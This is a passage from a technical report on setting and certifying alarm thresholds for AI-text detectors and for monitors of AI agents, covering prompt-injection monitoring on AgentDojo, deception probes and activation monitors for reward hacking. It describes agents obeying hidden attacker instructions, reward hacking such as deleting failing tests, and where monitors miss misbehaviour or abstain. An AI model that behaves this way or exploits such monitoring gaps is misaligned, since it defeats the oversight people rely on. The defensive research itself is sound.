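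The combined score catches 55.5% of AI texts, five percentage points more than Binoculars on cleaned text, with one extra false alarm. Replacing the eight genre classifiers with a shared one, at the same weight, cuts detection by 11 percentage points. Knowing the genre therefore helps to separate human from AI text, as well as to set a threshold. But the training used 5,692 labelled texts, including AI texts from every genre. The gain also disappeared with two other pairs of language models when Cui and colleagues compared detectors at equal false-positive rates.

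Cui and colleagues could not have set a threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate in each genre by ranking that genre's calibration texts. With 375 texts, the smallest possible empirical p-value is 1 in 376, or 0.27%. The full RAID dataset has just enough human texts to reach 0.1% in every genre, but using them would leave only 144 film reviews for testing.

### The most that separate thresholds could gain

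Su, Ye and colleagues (*READER*, 2026) measured the most that separate thresholds could help. Their test set has 9,600 texts, half of them written by humans, from 11 sources including debates, news, stories, scientific writing and business reviews. For each of 15 existing detectors, they found the single threshold with the highest accuracy on the whole test set, then the best threshold for each source.

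| Detector | Accuracy, one threshold | Accuracy, one per source |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| Binoculars | 72.0% | 84.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 85.5% |
| AdaDetectGPT | 58.5% | 80.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| ImBD | 72.8% | 92.0% |
| BiScope | 83.2% | 88.8% |

Every detector improved, by 5.6 to 23 percentage points. (In these results, detectors that need a separate language model to score the text used Gemma-2-9B.) With a single threshold, some detectors were right less than half the time on some sources, which is worse than guessing.

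These figures are upper limits because Su and colleagues used the test labels to choose the thresholds. That choice can explain only a small part of the gain, however. The smallest source has 509 test texts, and if half of them are human, a detector with random scores would gain only about three points from tuning its threshold on them. The share of AI texts in each source is a larger uncertainty. If it varies between sources, part of the gain comes from adjusting to prevalence, not to human writing style.

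A detector with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms. If ImBD's errors at 92.0% accuracy are split evenly between human and AI texts, it flags 8% of human texts, 80 times the rate that Cui and colleagues aimed for. The comparison shows that scores shift a great deal between genres, but not how much separate thresholds would help a detector that must rarely flag human text.

### Predicting a threshold from the text

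The MoSEs method of Wu and colleagues predicts a threshold for each text from its features, without first assigning the text to a genre. The method can use the scores of any existing detector.

1. Collect reference texts with known authorship. For each, record its length, how predictable its words are to a language model, how much it repeats itself and how varied its vocabulary is, along with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
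2. Group the reference texts into clusters with similar embeddings.
3. For a new text, find the nearest clusters and select their reference texts.
4. Fit a model to the selected texts that predicts a threshold from the features. The probability that the new text is human then depends on how far its score lies below the predicted threshold.

In the simplest version, the last step is a logistic regression:

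P(human) = σ(predicted threshold − detector score)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the predicted threshold is a weighted sum of the features. The probability is 0.5 when the score equals the threshold. A more flexible version predicts the threshold with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Selecting similar texts resembles how Efron weights brain locations by distance.

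Wu and colleagues tested MoSEs on debate posts, scientific articles, stories and news, with 1,800 reference texts and 200 test texts per genre. With Fast-DetectGPT's scores, average accuracy rose from 85.6% with a fixed threshold to 94.1% with the XGBoost version of MoSEs. The gain was largest for news, from 74.0% to 90.0%.

The results do not include false-positive rates, but these can be worked out from the accuracy and the F1 score if each test set has 100 human and 100 AI texts. Human text is the positive class in the paper. If E is the number of errors, the number of human texts classified correctly is F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1)). For news, MoSEs makes 20 errors with an F1 of 0.8958, which gives 86 human texts classified correctly. The other 14 are false alarms, and the remaining six errors are missed AI texts. The same calculation for all four genres gives:

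| Genre | Human texts flagged, fixed threshold | Human texts flagged, MoSEs | AI texts missed, fixed threshold | AI texts missed, MoSEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate posts | 4 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Scientific articles | 10 | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| Stories | 6 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| News | 13 | 14 | 39 | 6 |
| Total | 33 | 32 | 82 | 15 |

MoSEs catches far more AI text but flags almost exactly as many human texts, about 8%. Its false-positive rates are also no more equal across genres, at 14% for news and 3% for stories. One would expect this, because its thresholds are fitted to classify as many texts as possible correctly, not to limit false positives in any genre. A developer could raise all the thresholds together, but 100 human texts per genre would be too few to confirm a low false-positive rate.

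Much of the gain probably comes from adding new evidence of AI authorship rather than from correcting for genre. Wu and colleagues tested versions of the method with parts removed, using scores from another detector, Lastde. A fixed threshold gave 83.9% accuracy. Calculating the threshold only from similar reference texts, which is close to having one threshold per genre, raised this to 84.9%. Predicting the threshold with XGBoost from all the reference texts gave 94.5%, and adding the selection of similar texts raised that to 94.8%. Repetition and vocabulary can themselves be evidence of AI authorship, so a model that uses them to predict a threshold is partly a new detector.

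The method also works with less data. With 200 reference texts for each of four other genres, accuracy using Fast-DetectGPT's scores rose from 85.1% to 91.0%. But the reference texts include AI writing, so correcting a monitor in the same way would require confirmed examples of misbehaviour in every domain.

### Calibrating within length bins

The method of Zhu and colleagues, multiscaled conformal prediction, needs only human texts and puts a limit on false alarms. It sorts the calibration texts into bins by length, for example up to 100 tokens, 100 to 200, and so on, and ranks the scores within each bin. For a limit of α and a bin of n texts, the threshold is the score at this position, counting up from the lowest:

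position = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 500 texts in a bin and a limit of 1%, the calculation gives 501 × 0.99 = 495.99, which rounds up to 496, so the threshold is the 496th lowest score. The detector flags a new text if its score is higher than the threshold for its bin. This is equivalent to calculating an empirical p-value within the bin. If exchangeability holds, the false-positive rate is at most 1% on average in each bin, and so at most 1% overall.

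Longer texts tend to score higher, so long human texts push a single threshold up, and the detector misses short AI texts. Separate thresholds for each length bin give short texts a lower threshold.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on four collections, each with 5,000 human texts for calibration and another 2,500 for testing. They set limits on the false-positive rate ranging from 20% down to 0.5%, and the measured rates stayed within them. At a limit of 0.5%, Binoculars' detection rate rose from 28.5% to 73.3% on the MAGE collection, but only from 64.2% to 66.1% on RAID.

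They also tried three standard ways of adjusting a detector's output to improve its accuracy, including Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores. With Fast-DetectGPT, all three still flagged more than 8% of human texts, whereas the length bins reduced the rate to 2.0%. As with MoSEs, improving accuracy did little to control false alarms.

The bins fail when they hold too few calibration texts for the limit. When Cui and colleagues applied the method with 3,000 calibration texts and a limit of 0.1%, most 100-token bins had fewer than the 999 texts they needed, so no text in those bins was ever flagged. The best result, catching 46.7% of AI texts, came from a single bin for all lengths, which is an ordinary global threshold.

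Length bins also don't guarantee that any particular genre stays within the limit on false positives. The limit applies to the mixture of texts in a bin, so poetry can exceed it if other genres in the bin have low false positive rates. Dividing texts by both genre and length would fix this, but at a limit of 0.1%, eight genres with five length bins each would require about 40,000 human-written texts.

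Group-adaptive threshold optimisation divides texts into groups, such as by length or writing style, and searches for a set of thresholds that brings the groups' error rates close together without losing much accuracy. Unlike conformal calibration, it needs labelled AI texts as well as human ones to measure accuracy. It also needs large groups. If a detector flags three of 1,000 poems and none of 1,000 recipes, equalising the two rates would mostly mean fitting the thresholds to chance. Equalising error rates does not necessarily lower them, since raising the number of false alarms in the best group also closes the gap.

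### Genres missing from the calibration data

All these methods do worse on new genres. Zhu and colleagues calibrated Binoculars on a single genre (news, abstracts or Reddit answers) and then tested it on other collections. False-positive rates were generally higher than after calibration on a mixture of genres, because a mixture is more likely to include something similar to the new genre.

MoSEs can select the most similar reference texts even for a new genre. With Lastde's scores, it raised accuracy from 75.0% to 86.0% on five-sentence stories and from 84.5% to 90.5% on Wikipedia paragraphs, still below the average of 94.8% on familiar genres. By the same calculation as before, it flagged 10% of human texts in each new genre. A fixed threshold flagged only 6% of the human Wikipedia texts, but the difference could be due to chance.

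Sometimes a detector's scores don't separate human text from AI text, so no threshold helps. Su and colleagues had four language models rewrite 150 human paragraphs from each of three new sources: European Union laws, emails and customer complaints. They again used the test labels to choose the existing detectors' best threshold for each source. When Grok-4.1 did the rewriting, Binoculars correctly classified 83.7% of legal texts but only 53.7% of complaints. A detector with random scores would also get about 53.7% after its threshold was tuned on 300 texts.

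Dugan and colleagues found that a detector called RADAR, with its threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its film reviews. They attribute such gaps to the detectors' training data.

READER, the detector that Su and colleagues built, doesn't use a threshold. It is a small language model that writes out its reasons and then labels the text human or AI. It was right on 95.3% of texts from familiar sources and 91% to 94% of those from new ones. On emails its accuracy was about 85%, with 44 or 45 errors in 300 texts whichever model had done the rewriting. Since the human emails were the same each time, most of the errors were probably human emails that READER flagged as AI. If all of them were, it flagged about 29% of human emails. Because READER gives no score, an operator has no simple way to lower that rate.

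### What carries over to misbehaviour monitors

Two findings about these detectors also apply to misbehaviour monitors. First, benign scores differ enough between domains to make a single threshold unfair, and the pattern varies by detector, so a developer would have to measure it again for each new monitor. Second, the objective used to set thresholds matters. Thresholds set from ranked benign scores controlled false alarms as long as the new cases resembled the old ones, while thresholds fitted for accuracy did not control them.

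The biggest difference between detecting AI-written text and monitoring agents is the supply of data. A person almost certainly wrote any poem published before language models existed, and Zhu and colleagues gathered more than 113,000 human texts. To label an agent's transcript as benign, someone has to read it and might still miss subtle misbehaviour. The Iris test, for example, had only 57 benign Gray Swan transcripts, and ranking them could not support a false-positive rate below 1.7%.

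Human texts also stay useful for longer than benign transcripts. A collection of human film reviews can be reused to calibrate next year's detector. Benign transcripts come from a particular AI model, and a new model's ordinary behaviour may score differently, so the developer needs new transcripts in every domain after each release.

A website usually knows a post's genre from where it was submitted, such as a recipe page or a film forum. An AI company often has to infer the domain from the transcript, and one conversation may move from coding to fiction.

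These experiments also provide little evidence about correcting for prevalence, because Zhu, Su and Wu and their colleagues tested on equal numbers of human and AI texts, and none of the methods estimates how common AI writing is in each genre. The experiments test corrections for benign scores but not the local fdr.

Calibration on human text also cannot reveal a loss of detection. RAID includes AI texts in which Dugan and colleagues replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, or inserted invisible characters. When Cui and colleagues ran Binoculars on samples of these texts without changing its threshold, it detected 4.2% of those with look-alike letters and 2.0% of those with invisible characters, compared with 75.5% of unedited AI texts. The false-positive rate on ordinary human text was unaffected, so an operator who checked only that rate would have missed the drop in detection.

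## Tool-using agents with too few benign examples per task suite

Researchers have far fewer benign cases for tool-using agents than for AI-text detectors, because an agent has to carry out a whole task to produce each one. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud audited monitors in four settings. To certify a threshold, Gao required 95% confidence that its true false-positive rate was at most 5%, or at most 10%. One setting had too few benign cases to certify any threshold.

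### What the monitors predict and what counts as one alarm

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit | Benign units for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input describes a high-stakes situation | One input | 69 |
| LASR | Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an attacker's instructions | One security case, attempted ten times | 100 |
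| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail at its task | One task template, with all its variants | 23 |

A benign unit here is one in which the predicted event did not happen. Only the AgentDojo monitor predicts something close to misbehaviour.

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. Its four task suites (workspace, Slack, travel and banking) are the domains, and each has its own tools. In the banking suite, for example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill while hidden instructions tell it to send as much money as possible to the attacker.

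Gao ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, ten times on each case. The monitor scored each attempt after the agent had read the hidden instructions and before its next action. A case's benign score is the highest score among the attempts in which the agent ignored the attacker, so the case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags any of them. If the agent obeyed the attacker in only some attempts, the case can produce both a false alarm and a correct detection. Every case contains an attack, so the false-positive rates do not measure how often the monitor would flag ordinary traffic.

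In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used only visible text, one that used activations, and one that combined both. For AgentDojo, Gao divided 583 cases into 345 for training, 119 for calibration and 119 for testing, with no user task in more than one group. Gao fixed the monitors and thresholds before the test, used the test cases only once and kept failed runs instead of replacing them. Gao followed a similar plan for ST-WebAgentBench. The results from the other two settings are weaker evidence because Gao had seen earlier results on the same benchmarks.

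### How many benign units a certificate takes

Suppose an engineer has m independent benign units and sets the threshold at the highest of their scores, so that the monitor flags only units that score higher still. Let α be the highest acceptable false-positive rate. The true rate can exceed α only if none of the m units landed in the top share α of the benign score distribution. Each unit misses that top share with probability 1 − α, so

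P(true rate > α) = (1 − α)^m

For this probability to be at most δ, the engineer needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. A 5% limit then takes log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4 units, which rounds up to 59.

With more units, the engineer can use a lower threshold. If the threshold is the r-th highest score, the true rate exceeds α only if fewer than r of the m units landed in the top share α. The binomial distribution gives the probability:

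P(true rate > α) = sum over j from 0 to r − 1 of C(m, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(m − j)

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) develops this rule for classifiers in general. Gao applies it by choosing the largest r that keeps the probability at or below 5%. With AgentDojo's 100 units and a 10% limit, the probability is 2.4% for r = 5 and 5.8% for r = 6, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score. The rule assumes that the units are independent and that new benign units come from the same distribution, but that distribution can have any shape.

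Certifying each domain separately multiplies the cost:

| Limit on false positives | Benign units per domain | Three domains | 20 domains | 20 domains, 95% confidence in all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 87 | 580 | 1,140 |
| 5% | 59 | 177 | 1,180 | 2,340 |
| 1% | 299 | 897 | 5,980 | 11,940 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8,985 | 59,900 | 119,780 |

The last column is larger because each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. With 20 separate certificates, the chance that at least one domain exceeds its limit can reach 64%. Dividing the 5% risk among the domains avoids this but roughly doubles the number of units each domain needs.

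Related cases also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The benign Gray Swan transcripts in the Iris test provide about as much evidence as 21 independent transcripts, which is too little to certify even a 10% limit.

An engineer with only the minimum number of benign units also detects less misbehaviour. The highest of 299 benign scores is a stricter threshold than a 1% limit on false positives requires, and on average only 0.33% of new benign units exceed it. In the invented example of coding, negotiation and fiction, this threshold would typically lower the detection rate from 75% to about 57%. With 1,000 benign units, the threshold could be the fifth-highest score, and the average false-positive rate would rise to 0.5%.

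### A weaker guarantee needs less data

The empirical p-value needs only 9 benign units for a 10% limit, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%, because it limits the false-positive rate only on average over possible calibration sets. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) shows that with fewer units, a rule that provides even this guarantee using only a group's own data, treating all the group's cases alike and assuming nothing about their distribution, must always fall back on its default threshold.

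ST-WebAgentBench's 23 units would have met the weaker standard at both 5% and 10%. But that standard limits only the average false-positive rate across calibration sets, and an operator has just one set. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets and set each threshold so that at most 5% of the benign cases in that data set exceeded it. The true false-positive rate was above 5% about half the time. If Gao had set the ST-WebAgentBench threshold at the highest of the 23 scores, there would have been a 31% chance of a true rate above 5% and a 9% chance of one above 10%. Confidence at the 10% limit would therefore have been 91%, slightly short of 95%. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the stricter guarantee when a single violation is serious and there is enough calibration data, but small domains lack that data.

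### A certified threshold that failed on new tasks

These are the test results for the monitors that use activations:

| Setting | False positives, 5% limit | Detection, 5% limit | False positives, 10% limit | Detection, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| LASR | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

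Gao had decided in advance that a useful monitor should detect at least 80% of cases at both limits, and none of the monitors did. The false-positive rates for Models Under Pressure are low partly because its calibration set is small. It has 69 benign units, so the threshold for the 5% limit had to be the highest of these units' scores, which only about 1.4% of new benign units should exceed.

On AgentDojo, the threshold certified for a 10% false-alarm rate raised false alarms on 14 of 75 benign test cases, or 18.7%. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, so only about 5% of new benign cases, or about four, should have exceeded it. Gao calculates a 0.17% chance of 14 or more false alarms if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The other two monitors each raised 15 false alarms. Gao concludes that the test cases differed from the calibration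 cases, even though they came from the same four suites and the agent had not changed.

Dependence between cases may also have contributed. *AgentDojo* lists 97 user tasks, so Gao's 583 cases average about six per task, and the calibration set probably covers only about 20 tasks. If cases with the same user task tend to get similar scores, the calibration set has far fewer than 100 independent units, and the 0.17% is too low. Under either explanation, one of the certificate's assumptions failed, and the number of cases alone was not enough to detect the failure.

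At the 5% limit, the visible-text monitor raised two false alarms in 75 cases (2.67%). Both were in the Slack suite, where the 14.29% rate implies 14 benign cases. Two false alarms are weak evidence about Slack. A 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 2% to 43%. If all 75 cases were equally likely to raise a false alarm, both would fall in Slack about 3% of the time.

The monitor's two correct detections at this limit were also in Slack. It raised no alarms in the other three suites, so it missed every successful attack there. Efron's pooled cutoff for the brain scans had the same problem.

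The calibration set has too few benign cases to set a separate threshold for each suite, which would be the natural correction. Certifying a 10% limit takes at least 29 benign cases per suite, or 116 for all four. The calibration set has 100, so at least one suite will have fewer than 29 however the cases are divided.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) tests web agents in three business applications. Gao used one of them, SuiteCRM, which manages customer records. The activation monitor ranked cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.874, but SuiteCRM had only 23 benign templates, and a 10% limit on the false-positive rate requires 29. In this situation Gao's rule sets an infinite threshold, so the monitor abstains and never raises an alarm. Gao rightly does not count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

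Abstaining keeps a monitor within its false-alarm limit but leaves the domain unmonitored. An operator needs another safeguard there, and Gao recommends giving the agent as few permissions as possible and escalating cases.

### Longer tasks raise more alarms

All these certificates limit false alarms per unit, not per step. If each of n steps has an independent false-positive rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is

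1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5% and independent steps, the share of harmless tasks that raise at least one alarm is 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for 20. Real steps are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. For ten steps, it could range from 5%, if the same tasks raised alarms at every step, to 50%, if no task raised more than one alarm.

Domains whose tasks have more steps therefore raise more false alarms, even if individual steps score the same in every domain. If coding tasks take 20 steps and negotiations take five, a monitor with an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each step will flag 18% of harmless coding tasks and 5% of harmless negotiations. To flag 5% of each, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.26% per step in coding and 1.0% in negotiation.

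An engineer can correct for task length by scoring each task by its highest-scoring step and calibrating on those scores within each domain. But each task then counts as one unit, however many steps it has, so counting steps overstates the amount of calibration data. In the ST-WebAgentBench test, the agent completed 173 valid runs with 2,237 scored steps, and only 28 templates were benign. The runs averaged 13 steps, so a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms per step could flag nearly half of the harmless runs.

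In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight language models look for errors in solutions to physics problems. They reported the results of step-by-step checking separately because one flagged step was enough to flag a whole solution, so longer solutions produced more false positives.

The false-positive rate also depended on the number of attempts at each case. When Gao recalculated the AgentDojo thresholds for a single attempt, the visible-text monitor's false-positive rate at the 10% limit was 8.8%, compared with 20% for ten attempts. But the single-attempt results were very unstable. Across ten random seeds, that monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 4.8% to 94.4%. At the 5% limit, only four of the ten seeds had enough benign cases to set a threshold.

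### A threshold set on tokens instead of samples

Confusing tokens with samples can also make a monitor look better than it is. In *Did you lie?*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to reproduce a published probe that detects deception. The probe scores every token, and a sample's score is the average over its tokens. The published method called for a threshold that 1% of harmless samples would exceed, but the released code pooled the tokens from all the samples and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores.

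With that threshold, the probe caught 96% of deceptive samples in a role-playing data set. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on whole samples, the probe caught 73.2%. The probe's scores were the same in both cases, so the original threshold must have been lower, and more than 1% of the harmless calibration samples would have scored above it.

This direction is surprising because averages vary less than single-token scores, so a threshold based on tokens would normally be too high. Cooney and colleagues do not explain it. Perhaps pooling gives long samples more weight. If short harmless samples scored higher than long ones, their few tokens would have little effect on the threshold, which would then be too low for them. A pooled calibration set could have the same error if reply lengths differ between domains.

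### Whether shrinkage can replace the missing cases

An advocate of empirical Bayes could reply that these minimums apply only to an engineer who ignores other domains. Aldirawi and Guo say that their limit does not rule out methods that pool data. In the invented example, an engineer who knew that benign scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 could estimate a domain's mean from 23 units. A threshold set for 1% false positives would then typically give between 0.6% and 1.7%, whereas certifying a 1% rate would take 299 units. Shrinkage would reduce the error a little further.

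The saving comes from assuming the shape of the curve, and 23 units are too few to check that assumption. The crime stories in the invented example showed how much a wrong shape can raise the false-positive rate.

Shrinkage can also mean that a guarantee holds only on average over groups, rather than for each group. *Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas* (Bersson and Hoff, 2022) studies intervals meant to contain a group's next measurement at a chosen rate. If the model is right, empirical Bayes intervals achieve that rate on average over groups, but the rate for a single group falls towards zero as its mean moves away from the overall mean. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2020) requires fewer assumptions about how groups vary, but it also controls coverage on average, "without requiring good performance for every single unit".

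An average guarantee of this kind works poorly for unusual domains, which most need their own threshold. Shrinkage can set the threshold too low in one such domain and too high in another while the average over domains is still right.

Shrinking thresholds brought little benefit in one direct test. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) predicted people's attitudes to AI in 12 groups defined by race and education, with 32 to 355 calibration cases per group. Each prediction was a set of answers meant to include the person's real answer 90% of the time. They compared a single threshold, a separate threshold for each group, and separate thresholds shrunk towards the single one. The shrinkage gave a group of n cases a weight of n/(n + 50).

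For their strongest prediction model, the average gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups was 13.5 percentage points with a single threshold, 14.7 with separate thresholds and 13.3 with shrunken ones. Separate thresholds made coverage slightly less equal because the small groups' thresholds were noisy, and shrinkage did little more than reverse this effect. However, much of the gap came from chance variation between random splits of the data. When each group's coverage was averaged over 100 splits, the groups differed by only 5.6 points with a single threshold. Shrinkage might help more where real differences are as large as those between monitors' domains, but separate thresholds would also help more there.

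Bersson and Hoff's compromise uses data from other groups to decide which values look typical, then calibrates on the group's own data, so each group keeps its guarantee even if the model is wrong. They tested it on radon measurements from houses in Minnesota, where 46% of counties had five measurements or fewer. The intervals were narrower than those of a simpler method in 68% of counties, but wider in some unusual ones. A monitor could likewise use data from all domains to improve its scores and each domain's own benign cases to set the threshold.

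This compromise can improve detection, but a guarantee still requires just as many cases. The radon intervals had error rates between a fifth and a third, because a county with only a few houses has too little data for a much lower rate. Similarly, a domain with 23 benign tasks has too few to certify a 1% threshold, however much data the other domains have.

For a domain with too few benign examples, a shrunken threshold is probably better than no monitoring, as long as the operator reports the false-positive rate as an estimate. A certificate avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution or the similarity of domains. But as AgentDojo showed, it still depends on future tasks resembling the calibration tasks. A shrunken threshold does too, so operators need newly audited benign tasks to check either one.

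## Reward hacking predicted from score and context together

An engineer with too few cases to set a threshold for each domain can fit one model that predicts the probability of misbehaviour from both the monitor's score and its context. The context might include the domain, the length of the task and the actions available to the agent. The monitor raises an alarm whenever this probability passes a single cutoff. The domains share some of the model's parameters, so each needs less data of its own. MoSEs similarly predicts a threshold from a text's features.

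### What a regression can correct

The simplest such model is a logistic regression with a constant for each domain. For a score s in domain d,

log-odds of misbehaviour = a + b × s + c_d

If L is the log-odds at the cutoff and b is positive, the monitor raises an alarm when

s ≥ (L − a − c_d) / b

The domain term, c_d, therefore only shifts the threshold. To see what it contains, suppose benign scores in each domain follow a normal curve with mean μ_d and standard deviation σ, and misbehaviour adds Δ points. With π_d for prevalence, Bayes' rule gives

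log-odds = ln(π_d / (1 − π_d)) + (Δ / σ²) × (s − μ_d − Δ/2)

In the invented example of coding, negotiation and fiction, Δ is 3 and σ is 1, so the slope is 3 in every domain. Fiction's constant is 6.81 lower than coding's, 4.5 because its benign scores are higher and 2.31 because its prevalence is lower. A risk cutoff of 0.5 gives fiction a threshold of 5.30, the same as under the local fdr rule.

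The regression estimates only the total, 6.81. The total is enough to set a threshold, but an engineer who sees a large domain term can't tell whether the domain has unusual benign scores or an unusual rate of misbehaviour.

Adding an interaction between score and domain gives each domain its own slope as well:

log-odds = a + c_d + (b + g_d) × s

The slope equals Δ/σ², so it changes if scores are more spread out in one domain, or if misbehaviour raises them by less. It does not depend on prevalence. If fiction scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, the slope there would fall from 3 to 1.33. The old threshold of 5.30 would raise about 57 false alarms while catching three of the ten bad stories, and the threshold for a risk of 0.5 would rise to 8.18. (If benign and misbehaving scores have different spreads within a domain, the model also needs a term in s².)

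*Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) makes the same distinction for patients. Age may shift a test's results equally in healthy and sick people, so the test is just as accurate but needs a different threshold at each age. Or age may change how much the two groups' results overlap, which changes the accuracy too. In the review's example, a measure of insulin resistance, the overlap changes with age, especially in women.

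Estimating a slope for each domain requires confirmed misbehaviour in each, and ten bad stories would give a very rough estimate. The engineer can shrink the domain terms and slopes towards their averages, but this carries the same risks for unusual domains as before. The fit also doesn't limit false alarms in any domain. To limit them, the engineer could treat the fitted risk as a new score and set its threshold using benign cases.

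### A score for reward hacking

Researchers have tried this kind of regression on reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent taking a shortcut that meets a task's formal requirements but violates its intended objective. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test instead of fixing the program.

The score in these experiments comes from Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao's *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026). They fine-tuned small models from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families by training adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. They trained a control adapter on ordinary instructions, a hack adapter on examples of reward hacking, and other adapters on mixtures of the two.

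To calculate the score, a sparse autoencoder first converts the model's activations into features, few of which are active at once. A logistic classifier then estimates, at each token and in several layers, the probability that the activations came from the hack adapter. The score is the average of these probabilities. It rose with the share of reward-hacking examples in an adapter's training data, even for mixtures the classifier had not seen.

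But the classifier learned to tell two adapters apart, not to recognise particular acts of reward hacking, so a model with the hack adapter may have a high score while doing something harmless.

### Predicting an agent's next action

In follow-up experiments, researchers ran the same monitor inside agents that repeatedly observe, reason and act. The main setting was Gameable ALFWorld, a text-based household game modified so that agents can earn reward without doing the task. At each step, the researchers used three kinds of information to predict the next action:

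- Activation: the reward-hacking score, including its average, its final value and its trend late in the step.
- Entropy: the same summaries of how uncertain the model was about each token.
- Context: the reasoning budget, the step number, the previous action and indicators of the situation, such as whether an exploitable action was available.

A logistic regression combined them:

log-odds of the event at step t + 1 = constant + weighted sum of the features at step t

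None of the listed features is a product of score and context, so context could only shift the threshold on the score. The researchers kept all steps of an episode in the same cross-validation fold so that the model could not train on one step and be tested on its neighbour.

They measured average precision, which averages the share of correct alarms over all thresholds, weighting each threshold by how many additional events it catches. Random scores would give an average precision equal to the base rate. The base rate was 53% for bad actions, a broad category, and 2.5% for explicit exploits. These are the results for Qwen, over 7,322 steps:

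| Event at the next step | Features | Average precision | Gain over base rate | Events found in the riskiest 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action | Activation | 0.549 | 0.020 | 19.7% |
| | Entropy | 0.632 | 0.102 | 25.7% |
| | Activation, entropy and context | 0.693 | 0.164 | 30.6% |
| Exploit | Activation | 0.134 | 0.109 | 67.9% |
| | Activation and entropy | 0.156 | 0.131 | 61.4% |
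| | Activation, entropy and context | 0.137 | 0.111 | 60.3% |

The activation score was almost useless for predicting bad actions. Flagging the riskiest fifth of steps found a fifth of the bad actions, as random flagging would. With all the features, about 81% of the flagged steps led to a bad action. But the agent with the control adapter also chose a bad action 43% of the time, so many of these bad actions were probably ordinary mistakes. An uncertain model makes more mistakes, which would explain why entropy helped.

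Adding context to activation and entropy did not help predict exploits, and reduced the gain from 0.131 to 0.111. The benefit of entropy is also doubtful, because activation alone had the highest AUROC (0.769) and found the most exploits in the riskiest fifth of steps, about 125 of 184, compared with 113 and 111 for the other two models. There is too little data to rank the three models.

The researchers also tested agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop, using activation and entropy. For Qwen, average precision for bad purchases rose by 0.044, but there were only 30 such purchases. The WebShop results do not include a full comparison of feature groups, so they provide little evidence about context.

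### The highest score and the most exploits

The agents' average scores did not match how often they exploited the game:

| Qwen agent, by share of reward-hacking training data | Average activation score | Bad actions | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 0.495 | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 39.9% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 55.5% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 77.2% | 45.0% |
| 100% (hack) | 0.966 | 60.4% | 1.9% |

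The hack agent had the highest score but exploited far less than the agent with half as much reward-hacking data. The 10% agent scored below the control agent and exploited more. With Falcon, the control agent had an average score of 0.075 and exploited in 4.3% of steps, while the hack agent had a score of 0.999 and never exploited, though Falcon's prediction data contain only 23 exploits. A classifier trained to recognise the hack adapter would probably score that adapter highest, whatever the agent does next.

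Benign scores also depend on the model. The control agent's average score was 0.495 for Qwen but 0.005 for Llama. Wilhelm and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.5, which is just above Qwen's average.

### A better reading of the score, or only prevalence

Context can improve predictions without improving the interpretation of a monitor's score. Suppose an exploit is possible in 10% of steps and the agent uses it in a quarter of them, giving a base rate of reward hacking of 2.5%, as in the Qwen data. A model based only on whether an exploit was possible would have an average precision of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.96, although it could not predict in which of those steps the agent would use the exploit. A fair test of a combined model therefore compares it with a model that uses only context and with one that uses only the score.

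The Qwen data allow a similar test, with the agent's identity as the context. The exploit rates in the table above imply about 368 exploits, twice the 184 in the prediction data. The reason is unclear, but halving every rate removes the discrepancy. Even with the halved rates, a model given only the agent's identity would have an average precision of about 0.185. That is a gain of 0.160, more than any of the three exploit models. For bad actions, the gain would be about 0.085, roughly half that of the full model.

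The activation score may therefore predict exploits partly because it distinguishes between the agents. It probably also helps predict exploits within a single agent. For the 50% agent at one reasoning budget, activation alone reached an average precision of 0.796, compared with a base rate of 0.465. But this was the best result among several feature groups and budgets, and it was based on only 39 exploits.

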